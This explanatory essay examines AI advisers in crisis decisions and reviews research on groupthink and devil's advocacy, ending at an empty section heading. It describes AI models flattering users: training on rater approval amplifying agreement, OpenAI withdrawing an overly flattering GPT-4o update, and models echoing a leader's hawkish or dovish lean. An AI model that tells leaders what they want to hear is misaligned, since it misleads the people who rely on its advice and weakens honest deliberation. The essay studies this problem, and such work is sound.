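# AI Advisers, Sycophancy and Groupthink in Crisis Decision-Making

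## Crisis groups, groupthink and AI models that agree with their users

In an international crisis, a government has hours or days to decide whether to respond to a threat with force, pressure or an offer to talk. The leader usually decides after hearing from an advisory circle of a few ministers, generals and aides. Political scientists have studied such circles for decades, partly because some of them settled on disastrous plans that several members privately doubted. Some leaders and their staffs now also use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions and draft papers. These models tend to favour the view the user already holds. If a leader inclined to attack and a leader inclined to wait both consult a language model, the advice could drive them further apart, push both the same way, or bring them closer together.

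Leaders have already begun to consult AI models. In December 2025 President Donald Trump asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. *Trump Asked Grok About Potential Blowback Before Kidnapping Venezuela’s President* (Novak, 2026) relays this account from TIME, whose source was an official in the room. Trump announced the capture on 3 January 2026. Defence staffs also have access to AI models. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that the Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil platform with a government version of Google's Gemini.

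### How leaders decide in a crisis

Staff do most of the work before the leader meets with advisers. Intelligence analysts assess what the adversary has done and may intend. Military planners draft options, with the forces each would need and the likely losses. Diplomats add what allies will tolerate and what the adversary might accept. Each layer of staff shortens the papers as they go up, so the leader may read two pages where the analysts read two hundred. The leader and close advisers then meet, often tired, and the leader chooses what to do.

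Shortages of time and information affect the whole decision-making process. A hurried staff may develop one option properly and add two weak ones for show. Information about intentions is especially scarce. When a ship crosses a line, its captain may be following an order to provoke or may have misread a chart.

Escalation is a move to a more forceful step in a dispute, on a scale that runs from protest through conventional force to nuclear use. A crisis gets out of control when each side answers the other's last step with a slightly bigger one and neither intended the result. People expect deliberation to interrupt that sequence, partly because a meeting takes time, which gives people a chance to discover a false alarm. The participants also know different things. The admiral knows how many missiles the fleet has left, and the foreign minister knows which concession the other government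 could justify at home. A plan that survives questions from both should contain fewer errors than one the leader makes alone.

All of this depends on someone who sees a flaw being willing to keep raising it. The final White House meeting before the US attack on Iran, on 26 February 2026, shows how a room full of advisers can fail to do so. In the account that Cyprus Mail (2026) published, everyone's position was known before the meeting began. General Daniel Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, detailed the risks, including the depletion of munitions and the difficulty of securing the Strait of Hormuz, but gave no opinion. Vice President JD Vance, for weeks the most vocal opponent, told Trump it was a bad idea but that "if you want to do it, I'll support you." Secretary of State Marco Rubio, privately ambivalent, gave a narrow technical answer. If that reconstruction of a closed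 meeting is right, the president had enough information but no adviser who would keep arguing.

The psychologist Irving Janis gave this kind of failure its best-known name, groupthink, in which a cohesive group's drive for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of alternatives. The Iran meeting fits only partly, because Vance objected and then stood aside without persuading himself that the plan was good. Groupthink goes deeper, because members stop examining the alternatives at all, but both end with a plan that nobody has tested hard.

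One old remedy for groupthink is the devil's advocate, a person (or now perhaps an AI system) assigned to argue against the favoured option regardless of their own view. Authentic dissent comes from someone who actually holds the opposing view. The two can sound identical in a meeting but still affect listeners differently.

Leaders also have a prior, which here means how much force they are inclined to use before they take advice. A leader with a hawkish prior leans toward force or threats, and one with a dovish prior leans toward restraint or concession. Neither prior is an error in itself, because some adversaries back down when threatened and others retaliate, and a leader cannot be sure in advance which kind they face.

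### How training on approval can reward agreement

A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language. Developers build one in stages. First they train a large network to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, which yields fluent prose and a great deal of absorbed knowledge but no particular disposition to be useful. Next they show human raters pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. From those choices they fit a second system, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

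1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A number, usually written β, sets the strength of the penalty.

This process can produce a flattering model even if nobody involved wants one. Suppose raters compare two equally good answers and pick the one that sides with the user 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the reward model scores the agreeable answer higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. Tuning to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 0.25, the multiplier is 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5, and a model that began evenly split now sides with the user roughly five times in six. The figures are invented, and real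 training is messier and rarely reaches the optimum, but in general a weak penalty lets tuning greatly amplify a mild preference among raters.

Feedback from ordinary users can do the same. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. According to TechTarget, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Developers also train models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer and agreement isn't rewarded, but a computer can't check a decision such as whether to run a blockade in the same way.

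Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer toward the user's stated or implied view without good reason. It is hard to identify mainly because agreement can be justified. If a hawkish leader asks about a strike and the evidence favours one, a model that recommends it is correct. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that must all be met. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a leading question or a claim of expertise; the answer moves toward that cue; and the shift makes the answer less honest or rigorous, for example by leaving a premise unexamined or omitting a doubt or a relevant alternative. The paper tests this rule on only 48 items, but the rule suits crisis advice better than a test of factual accuracy would, because a memo can be true in every sentence and still be sycophantic if it leaves out the option of waiting.

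Researchers can measure how common and how strong sycophancy is. Fortune (2026) reported that a study in the journal *Science* found some sycophancy in all 11 leading AI systems tested. The study's researchers told Stanford University (2026) that they can modify models to reduce it, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes the answer more critical. A government that buys an AI adviser is therefore also choosing, knowingly or not, how agreeable that adviser will be.

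### One blockade, two leaders

People who worry about AI advice in a crisis often have different mechanisms in mind, and an invented case helps to separate them. A large state's navy surrounds an island that a second state has promised to protect. Food on the island will last three weeks. The protecting state has five options, in rising order of force:

1. protest and open talks;
2. impose sanctions;
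3. escort merchant ships through the blockade;
4. fire on the blockading ships;
5. strike the ports they sail from.

Two leaders could face this crisis with the same intelligence and staff, and consult the same model. A hawkish leader, initially inclined to fire on the ships, might ask how to break the blockade before it gets stronger, while a dovish leader, initially inclined to impose sanctions, might ask how to end it without firing a shot. The wording of each question implies the leader's preference, even though neither leader has stated it.

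Suppose the model echoes each leader's view. The hawk receives a confident memo on the weakness of the blockading fleet and the risks of delay. The dove receives an equally confident memo on the damage the blockade does to the blockader's own trade and the danger of a collision at sea. Each memo is plausible, and neither leader sees the other's. The two leaders remain as far apart as before, or move further apart if the advice causes amplification, which means moving a leader further in the direction that leader already favoured. Removing a leader's remaining doubts may be enough to cause amplification, even if the model does not recommend a bolder step.

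Suppose instead that the model has a strong lean, a course it recommends when the user has shown no preference, and that wording barely shifts it. If the lean is toward escorting ships, the hawk moves down a step and the dove moves up one, so their positions converge. If it is toward striking the ports, both leaders move up. The lean may also differ by country. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested earlier models and found them more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. Two rival governments could therefore ask the same model the same question, and one could get more escalatory advice than the other.

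Deference to an AI model affects the whole group, regardless of what the leader typed. Suppose an aide reports the model's estimate that a blockading fleet is 85% likely to withdraw if escorts sail. An admiral doubts this but keeps quiet because they have no estimate of their own. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe this danger after running a workshop in which technology and regional experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. One participant compared an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that, under time pressure, a group with too much confidence in the system could converge on the system's answer and sideline experienced people.

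The experts' own behavior in the workshop did not fit the Kissinger comparison. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and to weigh its advice against that of the humans present. They treated it as one more source of advice to test before trusting, which slowed them down. The comparison is therefore a forecast by informed people about a system they did not have. Officials with a real system, a record of good answers from it and forty minutes to decide might behave quite differently.

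Deference can also set in among staff, where a leader is less likely to notice it. Hayes (2026), in *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, retells a CNN report about an analyst who accepted an AI tool's conclusion that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, then used AI to turn the finding into a credible-looking report. US planes took off before the error came to light. Even a routine summary involves selection, and AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* points to what a chatbot shows an official and what it leaves out. When such a report or summary reaches the leader's advisers, they may not know that a model helped produce it.

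| Effect | Advice to the hawk | Advice to the dove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model echoes the leader | Fire on the ships | Impose sanctions | The gap stays or widens |
| The model has its own lean (here, escorts) | Escort ships | Escort ships | The gap narrows |
| The group defers to the model | Whatever the model recommends | Whatever the model recommends | Objections in the room go unspoken |

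Each requires different evidence. To detect an echo, a researcher can hold the crisis fixed, change only the view the user expresses, and compare the answers. To find the model's lean, the researcher leaves out the user's view. Deference is a fact about the people who read the answers, so a researcher cannot detect it from the answers alone.

### Flatterer or frank adviser

The main worry about AI advisers is best read as a combination of these effects. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns of a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases, returning their own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis." A model that echoes a hawkish leader produces a memo the leader likes. When the leader takes that memo into a meeting, advisers who defer to the AI treat it as an independent assessment. An admiral who might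 have argued with the leader now has to dispute the AI's analysis as well, even though it only restates the leader's opinion.

Officials have long flattered leaders, who can partly guard against it because they know that officials want promotion, but an AI model that flatters them has no visible motive to discount. *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), an article in the journal *Global Policy*, treats sycophancy as an emerging risk in the software that militaries use for targeting and planning. TechTarget makes a related point about company executives, who hear little disagreement from subordinates and then turn to a chatbot whose answers are influenced by how they frame their questions. The problem is presumably worse for presidents.

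The main hope rests on the same absence of motive. A model has no career, access or friends to lose by telling a president that a plan is bad, and it can argue against the favoured option at any hour, as often as anyone asks. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought an AI assistant could break up groupthink if officials used it to attack preferred strategies and check for neglected alternatives. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) warns that AI may create echo chambers in which human and machine reinforce each other's biases, and argues that governments should therefore have systems built for candour.

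But training on approval also creates pressure to agree, even for an adviser with no career to protect. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes a small trial with Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The writer asked for a memo from the national security adviser to the president on joining Israel in an attack on Iran, using only material public by 26 February 2026. In about four minutes Claude produced four scenarios with probabilities and a blunt prediction that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to clarify. That was franker than anything Trump's advisers pressed on him that day in the Cyprus Mail account. However, the writer already knew how the war had gone, expressed no wish to attack and explicitly asked for the risks, whereas a president who wanted the war might have asked for a plan to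 win it.

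## Historical cases: what studies of crisis decisions show about groupthink

Most of the evidence on how advisory groups fail concerns American presidents and their advisers from the 1940s onward, whose meetings are documented in minutes, memoirs and sometimes recordings. None of these cases involved AI, but they bear on two questions that matter for AI advisers: what makes a group stop examining its plan, and how far advisers can sway a leader who already has a view.

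### Janis's model

In *Groupthink*, an early version of the theory, Janis tried to explain how intelligent people had approved terrible plans. President John F. Kennedy's advisers on the 1961 invasion of Cuba included Robert McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and the historian Arthur Schlesinger, so a lack of intelligence was a poor explanation. Janis went through hundreds of documents on that invasion, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and the escalation in Vietnam, and recognised the conformity that psychologists had produced in experiments with ordinary citizens. He contrasted these cases with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

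Janis's model is a causal chain that begins with conditions that make groupthink likely. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research (Esser, 1998), lists four from Janis's 1972 book: the group is cohesive, it has little contact with outsiders, its leader promotes a preferred option, and it has no methodical way of comparing options. The 1982 revision, which drew on the Watergate cover-up, added three more: members think alike, an outside threat puts them under high stress, and their self-esteem is temporarily low, for instance after a recent failure.

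Janis's theory explains groupthink mainly by cohesion. Members of a cohesive group come to want unity for its own sake, so their doubts fade before anyone has to suppress them, even though Janis accepted that members who feel secure worry less about being punished for speaking freely. Under stress, they also bolster one another's confidence, and examining the plan closely would threaten that confidence. Janis described eight resulting symptoms, which he later grouped under three headings.

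| Heading | Symptom | Example from Janis's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the group | Illusion of invulnerability | The admiral at Pearl Harbor joked about Japanese carriers that his staff could no longer locate |
| | Belief in the group's own morality | President Lyndon Johnson's advisers treated civilian deaths as one item on a checklist for choosing bombing targets |
| Closed-mindedness | Shared rationalisation | Officials predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to talks, and that four more would do it if six did not |
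| | Stereotypes of the enemy | Kennedy's advisers assumed that Fidel Castro's air force was too feeble to matter |
| Pressure toward uniformity | Pressure on doubters | Johnson greeted a sceptical aide, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| | Self-censorship | Schlesinger opposed the Cuban invasion on paper and kept quiet in meetings |
| | Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and two senior ministers held very different assumptions about the invasion plan |
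| | Mindguards, who shield the group from unwelcome information | Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group |

Later researchers counted seven mistakes that groups make under groupthink. The group considers few options, often only two, and does not think through its objectives. It neglects the risks of the option it favours and never reconsiders those it rejected early. It seeks little information from experts, notices mainly the facts that suit its plan, and does not prepare for setbacks. These mistakes make failure more likely.

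Janis proposed nine remedies:

1. The leader asks every member to act as a critic, and accepts criticism in turn.
2. The leader does not state a preference at the start.
3. Several groups work on the same question under different leaders.
4. Members try out the group's thinking on trusted staff in their own departments.
5. Outside experts attend and challenge the core members.
6. At least one member plays devil's advocate whenever the group evaluates options, a device that researchers have since tested in experiments.
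7. The group spends a good part of its time on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions.
8. The group splits into subgroups, which then meet to argue out their differences.
9. After a preliminary agreement, a "second-chance" meeting lets everyone air their remaining doubts.

Janis admitted that his remedies for groupthink have drawbacks. Debate may drag on when a crisis needs a quick answer, criticism can cause resentment, and every extra group increases the risk of a leak. Several remedies take days, which staff may not have in a fast-moving crisis.

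### The Bay of Pigs and the Missile Crisis

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. The plan wrongly assumed that Washington's role would stay secret, that obsolete bombers would destroy Castro's air force on the ground, and that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army. Janis blamed much of this on faulty intelligence, but found that none of Kennedy's advisers had even questioned the CIA's planners about their assumptions regarding Castro's forces.

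Kennedy probably raised more doubts than anyone else in the meetings, but he ran the meetings in a way that kept other people's doubts from being discussed. When someone voiced a tentative worry, he let the CIA's representatives rebut it immediately and did not ask whether others shared it. Senator J. William Fulbright spoke against the plan at Kennedy's invitation, and when he finished, Kennedy moved to the next item. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked everyone to vote except Schlesinger, the only person there he knew had serious misgivings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him that "the President has made up his mind. Don't push it any further."

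Eighteen months later an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy consulted much the same people, but he had changed the procedure. He told them to question everything as generalists rather than defend their departments' positions. Outside specialists joined the discussions. The group divided into smaller teams that drafted rival plans and criticised each other's, and Kennedy stayed away from some sessions to avoid steering them. The group at first preferred air strikes but came to favour a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Because the membership had hardly changed, Janis credited the new procedures. Many of the nine remedies come from what this group and the Marshall Plan's designers did.

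This is a better comparison than most in history, but it is not an experiment, because Kennedy had changed. He had learned from a public humiliation to distrust confident briefings, which does not fit well with the 1982 model, in which a recent failure makes groupthink more likely. He also settled the crisis partly outside the group. On 27 October Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be removed, and only a handful of the advisers knew. Good deliberation may have kept Kennedy from bombing Cuba on the first day, but it does not explain the whole outcome.

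Clark McCauley, whose 1989 reanalysis Esser describes, split the Missile Crisis into two decisions. The advisers first agreed quickly, and with signs of groupthink, that the United States needed a tough military response, and then carefully considered what form it should take. So the group Janis held up as a model of good procedure may have argued well about which forceful step to take after barely discussing whether to take one. A devil's advocate, human or AI, who attacked only the air strike would have left the earlier decision unchallenged.

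### Testing the model on more crises

Janis chose most of his cases because they had ended badly, which makes the symptoms hard to interpret. Suppose seven in ten crisis groups have a domineering leader and such leaders make no difference to the result. About seven in ten fiascos would still have one, and a researcher who read only about fiascos would find the pattern striking. Janis's two successful cases are too few to correct for this, especially since he knew how they ended. Hindsight also affects the sources. Schlesinger wrote of bitter self-reproach for staying silent about the Bay of Pigs invasion, and would hardly have done so if it had succeeded.

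Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, studied a broader sample of 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. They scored each crisis for the seven defects of decision-making, and outside experts rated its effect on vital US interests and on the level of international conflict. Crises with many defects tended to end worse on both measures. This supports the last step in Janis's theory, that a poor process leads to a poor result, but the study did not test the earlier steps, including the role of cohesion. The scores also depend on the accuracy of the histories behind them. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Missile Crisis, the best-documented of the 19, and found that the study had relied on sources that newer evidence showed to be incomplete. The sources for the more obscure crises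 are unlikely to be better.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested more of the chain in 1992, in what Esser considers the most rigorous study of historical cases. They examined five cases that Janis had called groupthink, the two successes, and three that he had suggested as candidates. For each case, they used a Q-sort, in which a coder ranks a fixed set of descriptions of a group from most to least fitting. They then compared the resulting profile with those of an ideal groupthink group and an ideal vigilant group. The results supported all seven of Janis's original classifications. However, the coders worked from the views of historians who had written about each case, and some of those historians may have absorbed Janis's interpretation.

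The three new cases are more informative. Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which made concessions to Nazi Germany in 1938 and 1939, matched the groupthink profile. It seems to have agreed too soon on restraint, whereas Janis had expected groupthink to make groups callous toward enemies and quick to bomb. Premature agreement can evidently favour hawks or doves, depending on which way the group leans at the start. The profile did not fit the other two cases, President Gerald Ford's rescue of the ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia and President Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Carter's mission failed in the desert and eight servicemen died, though the planning group looked more vigilant than conformist. A careful group can still fail, so a bad result is weak evidence that the advice was bad.

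Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow have done the most work on larger samples. In *Antecedents of groupthink*, Schafer and Crichlow (1996) built on the study of 19 crises to identify the conditions that preceded errors. These were a lack of impartial leadership, a lack of methodical procedures, closed-mindedness, overestimation of the group and pressure toward uniformity. Similarity among members and a recent failure were not among them. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, with 21 foreign-policy experts rating the outcomes. Stress and shortage of time made very little difference to the quality of the process or the result. How the group was organised and how it handled information mattered for both national interests and the level of conflict.

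Their largest study, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2010), covers 39 cases across nine administrations. According to a review by the former diplomat Fulton (2010), it uses 37 variables: 11 for the situation, 11 for the group's structure, eight for its process and seven for the leader's psychology. Only one situational variable was statistically significant, while structure and process were again associated with the quality of outcomes. Because the study has almost as many variables as cases, a finding about any single variable could easily be a fluke, but the broad pattern has now appeared in more than one sample. Fulton reads the tables as showing one consistently harmful trait in leaders, distrust of other people's motives. Fulton also notes that the researchers acknowledge examining only one side of each dispute, even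 though a government that deliberates well can still lose to an adversary that deliberates better.

### Weak cohesion, strong leaders

These studies weaken the part of the theory that Janis cared about most, the role of cohesion. Tetlock and colleagues found strong statistical links from faulty structure and procedure to the drive for agreement, and from there to the symptoms of groupthink and defects in decision-making, but only a weak link from cohesion. Laboratory experiments gave similar results. Esser cites a pooled analysis of nine experiments that found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. In one experiment, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Groups of students and strangers may not behave like a cabinet, and some experimenters created "cohesion" simply by telling people that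 their personalities were compatible. Still, the historical and laboratory evidence agree more closely here than they usually do.

The evidence for the role of directive leadership is much stronger. In several experiments, groups whose leaders pushed a solution shared less information or proposed fewer alternatives. The management researcher Carrie Leana found that groups tended to give in to a leader who announced a preference early, even though their members privately agreed with the choice less than members of other groups did. Such a leader may get a united recommendation that members privately doubt. However, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) note in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* that few experiments have shown that directive leaders or restricted discussion make the final decision worse. They also counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years,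 and found it ironic that so many people had accepted a theory about conformity on so little evidence.

*The Polythink Syndrome*, a book on presidential decisions about war, argues that advisory groups are often divided, which is the opposite of groupthink. The group behind the 2003 decision to invade Iraq may be an example. In a passage that Fulton quotes, Schafer and Crichlow call it "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away". Janis wanted less cohesion in advisory groups, but Schafer and Crichlow prefer a balance between cohesion and contrarian input. An AI adviser that raised more objections would do little to help a group that already had plenty and no orderly way to settle them.

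### Political calculation

The organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer offered a different explanation for two of Janis's main cases. By 1998 historians could use declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam that did not exist when Janis wrote. Kramer found little in them to suggest that a wish to preserve a friendly group had driven either decision. Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political consequences, especially the losses and damage to their reputations they wanted to avoid. Kennedy had inherited the invasion plan from President Dwight Eisenhower and had campaigned for a harder line on Castro, so cancelling the invasion would have made him look weak. On this reading, the presidents made bad decisions for reasons they understood, and their advisers' silence was not the main cause.

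Political motives and a silent group can occur together, and memoirs are not neutral about either. McCauley's reanalysis classed the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, the two cases Kramer reread, as decisions involving compliance, in which members agree in public but disagree in private. In the other groupthink cases, members had come to believe in the plan. One would expect compliance when advisers see that the president has political reasons for a choice. JD Vance's conduct before the attack on Iran looks much the same.

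The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. If advisers are complying despite private objections, the leader needs to draw those objections out and make it safe to voice them. If they have persuaded themselves, someone has to bring in doubts from outside the group. And if Kramer is right about the presidents, even an excellent military critique of the Cuban plan might have failed, because it would not have given Kennedy a way to cancel the invasion without political damage.

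### How much advisers move presidents

If leaders mostly follow their own views, the quality of advice hardly matters. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, on a far larger scale than any earlier study. They collected the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, including 791 formal sessions of the National Security Council. The records contain 104,504 contributions by 1,134 people. The meetings were not chosen by outcome, so the study largely avoids the selection problem in Janis's work on fiascos.

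The researchers had to estimate how hawkish each person was without using that person's recommendations, which would have made the argument circular. They took 15 relevant questions from Cold War surveys of American foreign-policy elites, such as ones about using force to contain communism, and trained a statistical model to predict the answers from facts such as birth decade, education, party, and military or diplomatic experience. They then applied the model to the biographies of the people in the meetings, adjusting for the parties' changing positions. The resulting scores are rough. Two officers with similar careers get similar scores even if one is much more cautious, and Eisenhower is rated fairly dovish despite the many confrontational decisions made during his presidency.

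Even so, the scores predicted what advisers recommended. The researchers read records of a further sample of 425 meetings by hand and found that advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th. They then weighted advisers by how often they spoke and held other factors constant. The predicted number of conflictual decisions the president made per meeting rose from about 0.13 with the most dovish set of advisers to 0.41 with the most hawkish. The equivalent change in the president's own hawkishness had almost no effect (0.252 to 0.257), though eight presidents are too few to be sure of this.

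A president who wants conflict could invite hawkish advisers, so their hawkishness might reflect the president's views rather than influence the decision. Jost and colleagues tested for this in several ways. They compared meetings within the same administration, controlled for the agenda, and found that advisers' hawkishness varied far more within administrations than between them. They also set the meetings aside and looked at the most senior advisers month by month, and found that the United States entered more militarised disputes when those advisers were more hawkish. The effect of advisers held both in and out of international crises. Presidents may still choose advisers to suit a coming decision, but these findings make that less likely to explain the whole pattern.

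The study also challenges the idea that leaders arrive with fixed beliefs. In a sample of 270 meetings, about one in three presidential contributions asked others for information, ideas or recommendations, and 64% of the meetings included some debate. The researchers take this as evidence that presidents often had not made up their minds. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Kennedy asked many questions before the Bay of Pigs, and the study does not distinguish presidents who formed a first opinion from those who changed one.

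In one of the study's additional tests, the effect of hawkish advisers did not depend significantly on how far their views were from the president's, so they appear to have pushed hawkish and dovish presidents alike toward conflict. In this respect they resemble an AI model with strong leanings of its own more than one that echoes its user. Advisers in these records were, if anything, less likely to emphasize hawkish themes under a hawkish president, which is roughly the opposite of sycophancy.

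That influence depends on advisers who can disagree without fear and a leader who includes them, so Jost and colleagues expect advisers to have less influence under dictators and very closed-minded leaders. American presidents can also exclude advisers, as Johnson did in 1965 when he kept Vice President Hubert Humphrey out of discussions of Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. A president who consults a chatbot can leave out all the human advisers.

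## Experiments and institutions: do devil's advocates improve decisions?

Janis wanted at least one member of every crisis group to play devil's advocate, and one of his own cases seemed to show that this works. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy gave the role to his brother Robert. *Creating contrarian teams*, by the decision researchers Sunstein and Hastie, quotes Janis crediting the assignment with breaking up a premature consensus. Eighteen months before the crisis, Robert Kennedy had told Schlesinger to stop objecting to the Bay of Pigs landing, so the assignment may have turned someone who enforced agreement into a critic. But he was also the president's brother and attorney general, so nobody can tell whether the group listened because of the assigned role or because of who he was. Experiments can separate these explanations because researchers decide who objects, what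 the objector says and what the others know about it.

### Assigned critics against consensus

Many of the early experiments came from management researchers who wanted to stop companies from adopting the first plausible plan. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published the best-known comparison in 1986. Groups of four worked on a business case, recommended a strategy and listed the assumptions behind it. In the devil's advocacy groups, one pair drafted a plan, the other pair criticized it but did not have to offer an alternative, and the first pair revised it. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the second pair built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two pairs debated. The consensus groups talked until all four members agreed. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups above those of the consensus groups,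 and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to compare groups' recommendations with those of their individual members. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better recommendations than their best member. Consensus groups did not significantly outperform their average member, so a cabinet that decides by consensus may gain little from meeting.

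Charles Schwenk pooled the results of the experiments to date in a 1990 meta-analysis. Many of them used an "expert" baseline, in which the decision-maker receives one plan and nobody criticises it. Devil's advocacy produced better decisions than this baseline, while dialectical inquiry did so less consistently. Valacich and Schwenk found in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations.

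The evidence is less clear on which form of argument is best. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups on a messy planning task. They found better assumptions with devil's advocacy than with dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, though the groups took longer. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design using a business simulation with 16 groups of students and eight of managers. This time members were more satisfied with the arguing methods than with consensus. That result deserves little weight because there were only two groups of managers per method, but Chanin and Simko fairly criticized the original study for having judges score the plans on paper without finding out whether they would have worked.

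A more serious gap is that these experiments mostly leave out the leader, whom a devil's advocate in a real crisis would have to contradict. The historical evidence points to directive leaders as a main cause of premature agreement. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from five decades and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. Leadership clearly played a part in the organisations but was missing from the experiments.

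### The same words from a believer and a role-player

The management experiments compare assigned criticism with no criticism. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether assigned criticism works as well as criticism from someone who means it. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table behind partitions and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, choosing among eight bands that ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier testing that participants would want to pay little. Each participant learned that two others agreed with them. In some groups the fourth member agreed too. In others the fourth member argued for a large award, either as a real opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.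 The researchers had scripted everything on the screen, so the arguments were identical in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere opponent produced more thoughts of their own and weighed both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held. If a hawkish leader reacted the same way to a devil's advocate, the leader could end up more confident in the attack than if nobody had objected.

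Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether making the devil's advocate more credible would make the technique work better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. The devil's advocate's own views were either unknown, known to oppose the assigned argument, or known to match it. This made no difference. Only an authentic dissenter, who made the same argument without being assigned it, led participants to propose more solutions and more creative ones. However, the experiment did not ask anyone to make a decision that could turn out right or wrong, and a long list of ideas is not much use to a leader who has only an hour to decide. It also compared kinds of dissent with one another, so it does not contradict the finding that assigned criticism is better than none.

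Sunstein and Hastie offer two reasons why role-played dissent has less effect. Listeners know the objection is part of an exercise and discount it. The advocate has no real incentive to persuade anyone, and fulfils the assignment even if the group refutes every argument.

It can be rational for a leader to discount an objection that someone was assigned to make. As a hypothetical example, suppose a staff's assessments are wrong 10% of the time, and a colleague who speaks up only when worried objects to 60% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the right ones. When that colleague objects, the probability that the assessment is wrong rises from 10% to 40%. When a devil's advocate who objects every time does so, the probability stays at 10%. The advocate's arguments may still be good, but the leader can't treat the objection itself as evidence that the assessment is wrong.

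This cannot be the whole explanation, because devil's advocacy did not help even in a version where participants knew that the advocate believed the argument. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, since trying to change that person's mind is pointless. An authentic dissenter also takes a social risk by speaking and persists under pressure, which makes the others wonder whether they have missed something.

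Something similar may have happened to George Ball, the under secretary of state who opposed escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, a former White House aide, wrote in 1968 that colleagues had made Ball the in-house devil's advocate. They invited him to speak from time to time, felt they had heard the dovish case, and went on escalating. Ball believed what he said, but once he had that label, his colleagues could treat his dissent as routine.

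### Groups whose members really disagree

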